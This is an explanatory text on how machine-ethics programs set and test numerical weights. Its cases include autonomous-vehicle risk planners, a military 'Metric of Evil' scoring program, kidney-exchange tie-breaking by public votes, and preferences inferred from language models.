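The argument from trust is the stronger one, but over 100 such shifts, always resuscitating saves 100 people, while recharging first saves 150. To accept this difference, a designer has to believe either that losing trust would lead to even more deaths, or that the patient in the room has a stronger claim than people who may need help later. The utilities could also include the loss of trust. Baum and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a full moral agent, but they don't think a robot is one.

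Instead, they apply rules before the calculation. If the task has high priority, the robot must answer. If the task has low priority and the battery won't cover both the task and the trip to the charger, the robot must recharge. In all other cases it may do either, and it chooses the option with the higher expected utility. The recharging rule also makes the original conflict rarer, since a robot that doesn't use its last power to fetch water will more often have enough for a resuscitation.

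The filter works only if the robot knows the task's priority, which it can't tell from the call. Baum and colleagues therefore propose weighing arguments, where the strength of each argument depends on the probability of a task and the importance of the rule that applies to it. Suppose strength is the product of the two, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the call is for a resuscitation and a 95 per cent chance that the recharging rule applies. If the resuscitation rule is 10 times as important as the recharging rule, answering scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and recharging scores 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the robot recharges. If it is 20 times as important, answering scores 1.0 and the robot answers. The designer therefore still has to choose weights for the rules when the task is uncertain.

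### A car between a truck and a cyclist

Driverless cars divide risk between people even when there is no emergency. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, and moving left increases the risk to the car's passengers, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Manufacturers have an incentive to favour the passengers, since people prefer cars that protect them.

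Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a planner that makes this choice explicitly. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible trajectories for the car.
2. Estimate the risk that each trajectory imposes on each road user.
3. Set aside any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every trajectory is above it.
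4. Give each remaining trajectory a cost for risk, lost time and discomfort, and follow the cheapest.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where each road user will be, with a margin of uncertainty, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability that the car will hit them. A trajectory's risk to a person is the highest value of probability times harm at any point along it.

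The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α).

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. Their relative speed is √(50² + 15²), or about 52 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 of that, or 49 km/h, and the car's by 90/1,590, or 3 km/h.

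An S-shaped curve then turns the change in speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area)).

The constants come from American crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. In the records, crashes on the driver's side looked worse than those on the other side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues removed this difference. They also left out age, gender and property damage.

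The harm score is the probability of an injury graded 3 or higher on a standard injury scale. A broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury both qualify, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Geisslinger and colleagues say they did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. But counting all serious injuries equally is also a decision, and probably a poor one for a car that can trade a small risk of death against a larger risk of a broken leg.

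### Five principles

The planner combines five principles, which pull in different directions.

| Principle | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Lowest total | Averages the risk over all road users |
| Equality | Averages the differences in risk between pairs of road users |
| Worst-off | Takes the largest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Discounts the risk to people who created the danger |
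| Maximum acceptable risk | Sets aside trajectories above a limit |

The first four form a weighted sum. In the version in Geisslinger's dissertation,

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × (largest harm)^γ − w₁ × average of (responsibility × risk),

where γ (gamma) is an exponent of at least 1. Average risk and responsibility share the weight w₁, so together they count each person's risk at (1 − responsibility) of its full size. If a cyclist runs a red light and the designer sets her responsibility at 0.5, the risk to her counts half in the average. Responsibility must stay below 1 so that the car never ignores anyone's risk entirely.

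To assign responsibility for a possible collision, the planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. A road user who would have to leave that area for the collision to happen is responsible for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share of the responsibility, because their vehicles create most of the danger on the road.

The case for the discount is that pedestrians might otherwise step in front of driverless cars, knowing that the cars will stop. Geisslinger admits that it could look like punishment. This is a serious objection, because a child who runs after a ball may break the same rule as an adult who is testing whether the car will stop, and the planner would apply the discount to both. Geisslinger and colleagues also concede that the planner can't recognise a pedestrian who is fleeing danger.

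Unlike the other principles, the maximum acceptable risk is a limit that no saving of time can outweigh while a safer trajectory exists. Geisslinger gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. The car overtakes if there is no limit, because waiting would take too long, but stays behind the scooter when the limit is one in ten million. Speed limits already involve a similar judgement about how much risk to accept for faster travel, although the judgement isn't expressed as a number.

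### Two trajectories

Geisslinger gives figures for a case in which the total rule and the worst-off rule lead to different choices. Here we apply them to a cyclist and a passenger. On trajectory A, the cyclist has a 50 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 1.0, and the passenger is safe. On trajectory B, each has a 50 per cent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Preferred |
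|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | |
| Risk to the passenger | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | |
| Total risk | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| Largest harm | 1.0 | 0.6 | B |
| Difference in risk | 0.5 | 0 | B |

With equal weights and an exponent of 1, A totals 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.75 and B totals 0.30 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.90, so the car chooses B, which has the lower total. The average risk would need more than 18 times the weight of each of the other two terms for the car to choose A.

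Many people would agree with B, but the rules that favour it can also give very bad results. In another of Geisslinger's examples, one option is certain to do the greatest possible harm to two people, and the other gives one of them a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.1. The equality rule ranks the first option higher because both people fare equally badly. The worst-off rule ignores probability, so it ranks a certain harm of 0.8 above a one-in-a-million chance of 0.9.

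Ignoring probability also makes the worst-off rule hard to combine with the others. Real collision probabilities are far below 50 per cent. If they were 0.05 per cent in the example, the average risks would differ by only 0.00005, while the largest harms would still differ by 0.4. The exponent γ is meant to shrink the worst-off term to a similar size, but it also changes the spacing between harms. With an illustrative exponent of 10, a harm of 0.3 counts as 0.000006 and a harm of 0.9 counts as 0.35, so three times the harm counts 59,049 times as much.

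The exponent doesn't matter if the worst-off rule is used alone, since any exponent keeps the harms in the same order. But in a sum, it affects which trajectory is chosen, so the combined cost fails the relabelling test unless the designer can justify the spacing the exponent creates between harms.

### Results in simulated traffic

Geisslinger tested six versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The selfish version minimised only the car's own risk. The combined version weighted average risk at 0.53, equality at 0.12 and the worst-off term at 0.35, based on an online survey. The table shows total harm scores across all crashes.

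| Planner | The car's occupants | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Lowest total only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

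Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one did 0.51 more harm to the car's occupants and 0.84 less to everyone else. It cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. But the lowest-total rule alone gave nearly the same protection and did slightly less harm overall. These results give little reason to add the other principles, although totals can't show whether a rule occasionally treats one person very badly.

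The worst-off rule did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, even though pedestrians and cyclists are usually the people a crash would harm most. This is probably because the rule gives up large reductions in the probability of a crash for small reductions in the worst harm that could follow.

The maximum acceptable risk made more difference than the choice between selfish and combined planning. Adding a limit of one in 100,000 to the combined planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening the limit to one in a million raised it to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and don't react if the car slows down.

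Those fixed paths also made it impossible to test the responsibility principle. There were few crashes, so the small difference between 15.21 and 15.54 may be due to chance. The crash totals also seem to rely on the planner's own harm model. If so, any error in that model would affect both the driving and the results. In February 2023, the team's university in Munich, TUM, announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

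### Objections and later planners

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner's use of ethical principles. Their objections, as summarised by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, are that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Opposition alone is not a flaw, since the weights are there to settle such conflicts. The objection about context is stronger, because John Rawls proposed the worst-off rule for the basic institutions of a society, and the planner uses it as one term in a sum for steering a car. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book arguing that the public must decide whom driverless cars save. Hölzer (2025) reviews it from a technical point of view in *Enter Technico*.

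Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection: the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The car's sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver didn't see it coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly the same crash would hurt each party. This second claim seems wrong, because the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist and the car's occupants different scores. But the planner does lack an estimate of how well other people can predict the car.

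Their own planner calculates the risk of each possible collision twice, once for the car and once for the other road user. It can minimise the car's risk, the others' risk or the average of the two. They compared these settings in 683 simulated scenarios. Minimising the average made the car's risk 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher than minimising only the car's risk did, and the risk to each other road user 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making the others much safer than the average did.

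At a merging point, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, so surprised drivers never swerved or braked, and the percentages describe estimated risk rather than injuries.

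*Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) trains a driving program by trial and error, using a risk cost that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm. The training repeats rare, dangerous events more often so that the program learns more from them. On recorded traffic with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the program had a lower ethical risk than the baseline methods and still drove well. But an engineer would probably find it harder to trace a particular manoeuvre to a weight than with Geisslinger's planner, which calculates a separate cost for each trajectory.

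### The Metric of Evil

Military planners also compare harms to different groups of people. With funding from the US Army, researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville built a program called the Metric of Evil, which estimates which of two military actions is less evil. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe it as a tool for commanders planning operations and a step towards robots that can make ethical judgements. The program does not control weapons.

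The program defines evil as harm that someone intended or could have anticipated. It covers 27 consequences, including deaths, injuries and captures among friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians, as well as homelessness, destroyed buildings and broken treaties. The user enters a low and a high estimate for each, and the program calculates

evil = sum over consequences of (n^D × m^F × w).

Here n is the number of people or things affected, m depends on whether the harm was intended or only foreseen, and w is the weight of that consequence. The exponent F controls how much intention matters. With the program's value of F = 3, a foreseen harm counts one eighth as much as an intended one if its m is half as large. Raising F makes the two less similar in this formula, although Reed and Jones write that a high F makes them similarly evil.

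To set the weights, the team asked 35 experts about four historical cases, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the American operation in Afghanistan. Twenty were Army officers or civilian staff, and the other 15 were religious professionals or professors. Each expert received two cases and judged which side's actions were more evil, both within each case and across the two. The team then adjusted the weights step by step until the program's answers matched the experts' as often as possible.

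| Consequence | Weight if none may be zero | Weight if zeros are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 30% | 90% |
| Civilians captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Enemy fighters captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| Civilians wounded | 8% | 0% |
| The other 23 consequences together | 59% | 0% |
| Value of D | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The version with zeros agreed better with the experts, but it also gives a score of zero to an attack that wounds 10,000 civilians without killing or capturing anyone, which presumably few of those experts would accept. It probably agreed better because civilian deaths were enough to separate the sides in these four cases, so the other facts didn't improve the match. Reed and Jones warn that the result may be an artefact of the small sample and suggest testing cases with few civilian deaths but a lot of other harm.

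### Whether a hundred deaths can count as ten

With D = 0.5, the program takes the square root of the number of victims, so a hundred deaths count ten times as much as one. The first death adds 1 to the total before weighting, and the hundredth adds about 0.05. At one point, Reed and Jones mistakenly say the opposite, that with D below 1 each further harm adds progressively more evil.

The best defence of the experts' judgments is that they were rating how evil the actions were, not how bad the outcomes were. An attacker who kills a hundred civilians may not be a hundred times as wicked as an attacker who kills one. That is plausible for assigning blame afterwards, but a commander uses the program to decide what to do, and the hundredth victim loses as much as the first. Even Taurek, who refused to add up deaths, did not think that a person's life matters less because others are also in danger.

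The square root also makes the result depend on how planners divide their operations. One attack that kills a hundred people scores 10, while a hundred attacks that each kill one person score 100 in total. A commander could therefore lower the score without saving anyone by combining the attacks into one plan.

It also favours riskier attacks. An attack that is certain to kill 25 civilians scores 5. If a program averaged scores over possible outcomes, an attack with an even chance of killing 100 civilians or none would also score 0.5 × 10 = 5, although it would kill 50 on average.

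Finally, D can change which of two plans looks less evil, even when the weights stay the same. In the figures below, both plans involve the same degree of intention.

| | Plan A: 100 civilians killed | Plan B: 81 killed, 225 captured |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.9 × 81 + 0.07 × 225 = 88.65 |
| D = 0.5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.07 × 15 = 9.15 |

With D = 0.5, plan A scores lower even though 19 more people die under it. The program treats small differences as ties, so it might rate the two plans as equally evil, but that would hardly be better. D = 0.5 is hard to defend as a rule for choosing between plans, though it may describe how the experts rated past events. A designer who wants a rule for choosing should set D to 1 for deaths.

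### Less evil and permissible

The most important limit Reed and Jones discuss is that the program only compares actions, and the less evil of two actions may still be wrong. If one plan would kill 50 civilians and another 60, the program ranks the first higher, but it can't recommend rejecting both.

They suggest adding standard cases that experts agree are permissible or impermissible. Any action less evil than a permissible case would then be permissible, and any action at least as evil as an impermissible case would be impermissible. This would work only if permissibility depended on the amount of evil alone, but many people think it also depends on what an attack would achieve, which the formula leaves out. An attack that destroyed an empty warehouse could get the same score as one that stopped a massacre if both killed the same number of civilians.

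The scores also reflect the morality of the people who supplied the judgements. Some of the experts found the definition of evil hard to use and substituted their own, so they may not all have been rating the same thing. The program leaves out motives and political circumstances because they are hard to measure. Users still have to make subjective judgements, such as whether a treaty violation is "major" or "minor".

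The program also gives no reasons for its answers, so a sceptical commander may ignore it and one who is too trusting has no way to notice when it is wrong. A robot using the same formula would act on every answer automatically, so Reed and Jones think reliability would matter even more.

The team did not consider the program suitable for practical use. Reed had also worked on software that helps nurse managers plan staffing, and found that users tend to treat a simple red or green display as conclusive. Reed and Jones say they have no well-tested way to prevent this.

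## Setting the weights from human judgement and testing the result

Designers often turn to human judgement when no theory specifies how much one consideration should count against another. The weights in the Metric of Evil were fitted to experts' verdicts on past events, and OPTN inferred some of the lung score's weights from people's choices. This works only if people's answers reflect reasonably stable weights, and several researchers have tested whether they do.

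### Comparing principles two at a time

In Thomas Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process*, people compare considerations in pairs and rate how much more one matters than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). *ff4ERA* (2025), a framework for scoring ethical risks, applies the method to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. An imagined expert rates physical harm as more important than violating her autonomy (3) and losing her trust (5), and violating her autonomy as more important than losing her trust (3).

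| | Harm | Autonomy | Trust | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Trust | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean of each row is the cube root of the product of its three ratings. Dividing each mean by the sum of the three means gives the weights.

The expert's ratings are slightly inconsistent. If harm matters 3 times as much as autonomy, and autonomy 3 times as much as trust, then harm should matter 9 times as much as trust, but the expert said 5. The *consistency ratio* measures such mismatches. It is 0 for perfectly consistent ratings and about 1 for random ones. This expert's ratio is about 0.03, below the limit of 0.10 that Saaty recommended.

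Real people are much less consistent. In *The four principles* (Page, 2012), 94 first-year psychology students compared six principles: avoiding harm, doing good, autonomy, justice, confidentiality and truth-telling. Their average consistency ratio was 0.32. Avoiding harm had the largest average weight, 0.25, and the others had between 0.12 and 0.16. Removing the most inconsistent students left these averages unchanged, but some students had very different priorities. One gave avoiding harm a weight of 0.48, while another gave it 0.07 and confidentiality 0.47.

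The weights also did not predict how the students judged actual cases. The students read four medical dilemmas, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses and one about a patient who wanted to end his life. None of the 24 correlations between a principle's weight and the judgement of a case was statistically significant, and the largest was 0.17. Page notes that the method produces small weights with a limited spread, which makes a link harder to detect, but also suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle counts. That would fit MedEthEx's training cases, where the reason for a refusal changed the right answer. If the details do matter this way, a designer should ask people about concrete cases instead of abstract principles.

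### Votes on kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are willing but incompatible swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used votes to break the ties.

They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient ought to count. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour such as drinking 53 times and general health 44 times. The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. Another 289 people then chose between every possible pair of eight patients who differed in these three respects. To turn the votes into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, another way of writing the discrete choice formula for health states, in which

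chance that a voter picks A over B = A's score / (A's score + B's score).

| Patient | Score from votes | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
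| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

On these scores, a voter would pick the first patient over the second with probability 1/1.236, or 81 per cent. This doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important, because a vote records which patient someone favours but not how strongly. If everyone thought age should matter slightly, the younger patient would win every vote and the ratio between the scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues accept that the scores may not be proportional to importance, and they never let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

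They then ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of matching. The exchange matched about 62 per cent of patients whether or not it used the votes, but when it used them, it matched patients at the top of the table nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. The evenly spaced weights in the last column gave almost the same results, so the order of the patients mattered far more than the gaps between their weights.

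That makes sense when a tie is between two patients, but the gaps between weights can matter when larger sets tie. Suppose one set of swaps would help the first and last patients in the table, and another would help two patients of the second kind. The first set scores higher with the weights from the votes, by 1.003 to 0.472, but the second scores higher with evenly spaced weights, by 1.998 to 1.993. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights. They say a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons in setting them.

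### People who contradict themselves

Most surveys ask each question once, so they can't show whether people would give the same answers the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation.

The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people. Participants departed from their own usual answer no more than 1 per cent of the time on three easy pairs, but 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three contested pairs. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited three. Only five participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

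People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated each person's weights and found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients' totals were close. Human judgement is therefore least reliable when a small change in a weight would alter the result.

To see how much this matters for a program, they fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only a little more than the 73 to 78 per cent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers, since models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 89 per cent of the time. A designer can reduce the problem of inconsistent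 answers by asking the contested questions several times and recording each weight as a range.

### Software fitted to one medic

Averaging many people's answers hides their disagreements. The US military research agency DARPA has a programme called In the Moment that instead fits software to the individual who will rely on it. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*. Experts in battlefield triage often disagree and there may be no single right answer, so a medic may prefer to delegate to software that decides as they would.

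To measure a medic's attributes, Cohn and colleagues present short scenarios that force a hard choice, such as treating one severely wounded patient or several moderately wounded ones. They record each attribute as a probability distribution instead of a single number, because the same medic may choose differently in different situations. They then measure the fit between medic and software by how closely their distributions match. They estimate that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they use fewer and smooth the results statistically, which fills the gaps between answers without supplying the missing information.

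The programme's later results come from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They scored medics on four attributes:

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Gives weight to patients' moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Gives priority to patients closer to the medic's own unit |
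| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones |

The analysis covered 64 military medical personnel, who rated their trust in software that matched their own attributes to different degrees. Trust tended to be higher when the match was closer, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Both correlations are weak: 0.22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when the medics had to choose which software to delegate to, they chose the matched version over the unmatched one 85 per cent of the time, though many of them may have preferred it only slightly.

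A medic can trust software that makes the wrong decisions. One who favours his own unit will probably trust software that does the same, and the software will then repeat his bias for every patient. The first Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment, so fitting software to a medic's affiliation score could make it break the law. Individual fitting is much easier to justify for "search or stay", where two competent medics can reasonably disagree. A designer could therefore fit that attribute to the medic and fix the weight on affiliation at zero for everyone.

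### Values inferred from language models

A language model that makes or recommends choices may already have weights that nobody set. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, describes a way to infer them. The researchers repeatedly ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They fit a utility to each outcome and then fit a curve for each group:

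utility of saving N people = a × ln(N) + b.

Setting two groups' utilities equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. *Utility Engineering* notes that asking a model directly about such a preference may produce a denial.

The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to differences in b. If two groups have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. A rate of 10 requires a difference of 2.3 times a, and halving that difference lowers the rate to about 3. A modest shift in a model's answers can therefore look like a large change in the value it assigns to people's lives.

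The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. The original prompts asked which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. When an outside researcher reran the published code with prompts that did say this, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. Mazeika replied that the original prompts were meant to compare two pieces of news, and that rates also moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. Both findings suggest that the 10 to 1 rate is poor evidence of what a model would do if lives depended on its answer.

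Other inferred values differ in how much they change when the prompt is reworded. *EconEvals* (2025) tested how six models weighed money now against money later, using 36 versions of a prompt. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the implied interest rates, and the version of the prompt had no significant effect. However, the versions differed only in the human names they contained, which is a weaker test than rewording the stakes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for hotel features. Paraphrasing changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers little and GPT-4o's more. Llama 3.3 70B's answers varied so much that the estimated value of some features could turn negative. Neither study was about lives, but they show that a designer has to test stability separately for each model and each kind of choice.

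### Agreement with experts

Once a program has its weights, designers often test it by comparing its answers with those of experts. Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists a 28-question Ethical Turing Test on the rules that GenEth had produced for medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88 per cent), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

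The 88 per cent figure is inflated because one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases that the program had learned from, so those questions mostly tested whether the other ethicists agreed with the project's own.

Only about 11 questions were new to the program, and the four outside ethicists gave 44 answers to these. They disagreed with the program 17 times across the whole test, so their agreement on the new questions could have been anywhere from 61 to 100 per cent. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out their ethical features would improve the result. That might remove misunderstandings, but it could also steer ethicists towards the program's answer.

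A better test reports results on *held-out cases*, which were not used to set the weights, separately from results on the training cases. It should also include people whose judgements did not shape the program. The score should be compared with the highest score realistically possible, since people do not always answer the same question the same way. Suppose someone faces a contested question with two possible answers and gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. A program that always predicts the usual answer will match a new response only 86 per cent of the time. The person's own answers from two sittings would match even less often, about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), because both can vary.

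Overall agreement can also hide effects on particular groups. In the kidney simulations, the votes did not change the share of patients matched, either overall or among those who were easy to match. They mostly affected pairs in which the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, which have the fewest possible swaps. The votes could determine whether a 70-year-old heavy drinker in that group ever received a transplant. Freedman and colleagues found this only because they broke down the results by blood type.

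### Finding out which numbers matter

*ff4ERA* scores each ethical risk by multiplying the estimated level of the risk, the certainty of that estimate, and the weight from the expert's comparisons. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a program's output changes when its inputs are changed.

| Risk | Level | Certainty | Published weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
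| Violated autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |
| Lost trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |

Changing one input at a time revealed that the score for physical harm fell as the patient's condition went from mild to moderately severe, and rose again only at higher severity. This breaks the study's own requirement that raising an input should never lower the score. The study attributes the dip to overlap between its rules for "medium" and "high" severity, and suggests adjusting them. A designer might not have noticed the dip without this analysis.

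The study then varied six inputs to the harm score at once and calculated how much of the score's variation came from each. It concludes that the expert's weight had the most influence, but its text and table disagree. The text attributes 26.5 per cent of the variation to the weight alone, while the table attributes 16.1 per cent to the weight and 25.5 per cent to the certainty factor. The table is probably right, because an input to a product has more influence when it varies more relative to its average, and the study varied certainty from 0.5 to 1.0 but the weight only from 0.4 to 0.7. Each of these expert-set numbers had a larger effect on its own than any of the patient's measurements. When the effects of inputs in combination are included, severity has the most influence, at 30 per cent.

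This also shows how much a sensitivity analysis depends on the ranges the analyst chooses. Letting the weight vary from 0.1 to 0.9 would have made it look far more important. The ranges should therefore come from evidence, such as how much the weight differs between experts or between one expert's answers on different days.

The published weights also don't follow from the expert's comparisons, because the calculation contains arithmetic errors that a simpler check would have caught. Correcting them gives weights of about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, close to those in the earlier table. With the corrected weights, autonomy scores 4.3 and trust 3.7, which reverses their order. Similar errors produced the study's consistency ratio of 0.69, which led to the conclusion that the expert's ratings were inconsistent. The correct ratio is about 0.03.

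### A decision that flips within the error range

The most useful sensitivity analysis tests whether the robot's decision changes, because a score can change a lot without affecting what the robot does. In the earlier example of the refused tablet, calling the clinician scores +2 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores 0 on both. Benefit has a weight of 1. Suppose a survey of residents gives autonomy a weight of 1.8, with a 95 per cent range from 1.3 to 2.3.

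| Weight on autonomy | Call the clinician | Accept the refusal | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2 − 1.3 = +0.7 | 0 | Call |
| 1.8 | 2 − 1.8 = +0.2 | 0 | Call |
| 2.3 | 2 − 2.3 = −0.3 | 0 | Accept |

The decision changes at a weight of 2, which is well inside the range. If the error in the survey follows a normal curve, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the residents' true average is above 2, in which case the robot should accept the refusal. A program that reported only "call, +0.2" would leave out this uncertainty.

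A larger survey would make the average more precise, which might settle the question. The width of the range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so the designer would need a little over six times as many people to narrow it to between 1.6 and 2.0. But if half the residents have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 2.6, the average is 1.8, which no resident holds. Asking this woman how much she minds such calls would help more than surveying thousands of other people.

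### What to do with a near-tie

When different plausible values of a weight lead to different decisions, the program can hand the choice to a person, take the option that is easiest to reverse, or draw lots. It could also follow the higher score, since the loss from a wrong choice may be small. If the weight turns out to be 2.1, for example, calling the clinician was only 0.1 worse than accepting the refusal. Following the higher score is reasonable for small, one-off choices, but less so when the scores leave something out or when the same people lose every time.

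Anderson and Anderson favour handing the decision to a person, because they hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. The strongest reason to do so is that a person may find out more. A nurse can ask the woman why she refused, and her answer could turn a near-tie into an easy case. A person who sees only the same two profiles has no such advantage, and Boerstler and colleagues' results suggest that people are most likely to change their answers from day to day on close calls. Handing over the decision also takes time and attention, and here it means calling the clinician, which is one of the two tied options.

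The reversible option here is to accept the refusal for now and ask again in half an hour. The robot can still call later, but it can't take back a call that the woman felt was a betrayal. Waiting is reversible only while the medicine can be delayed, and the robot needs a limit on how many times it waits. Otherwise it may find the same near-tie every half hour and never call.

Drawing lots is more suitable when two people have nearly equal claims to something that only one can have, as in Diamond's case for tossing a coin. A transplant can't be reversed, and a committee with no further facts may have no better basis for choosing. A lottery is also better than leaving ties to the software. In the standard kidney exchange algorithm, details of the program determine which of the tied sets is chosen, and they could favour the same kind of patient each time. The voters in the kidney study had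 to pick one patient from every pair, so their votes don't show whether they would have preferred a lottery.

There is less reason to draw lots when only one patient is involved, because nobody else has a competing claim. Calling the woman's clinician on a random half of identical mornings would be no fairer to her. The robot should ask her again while the medicine can safely wait, and call the clinician when it can't.
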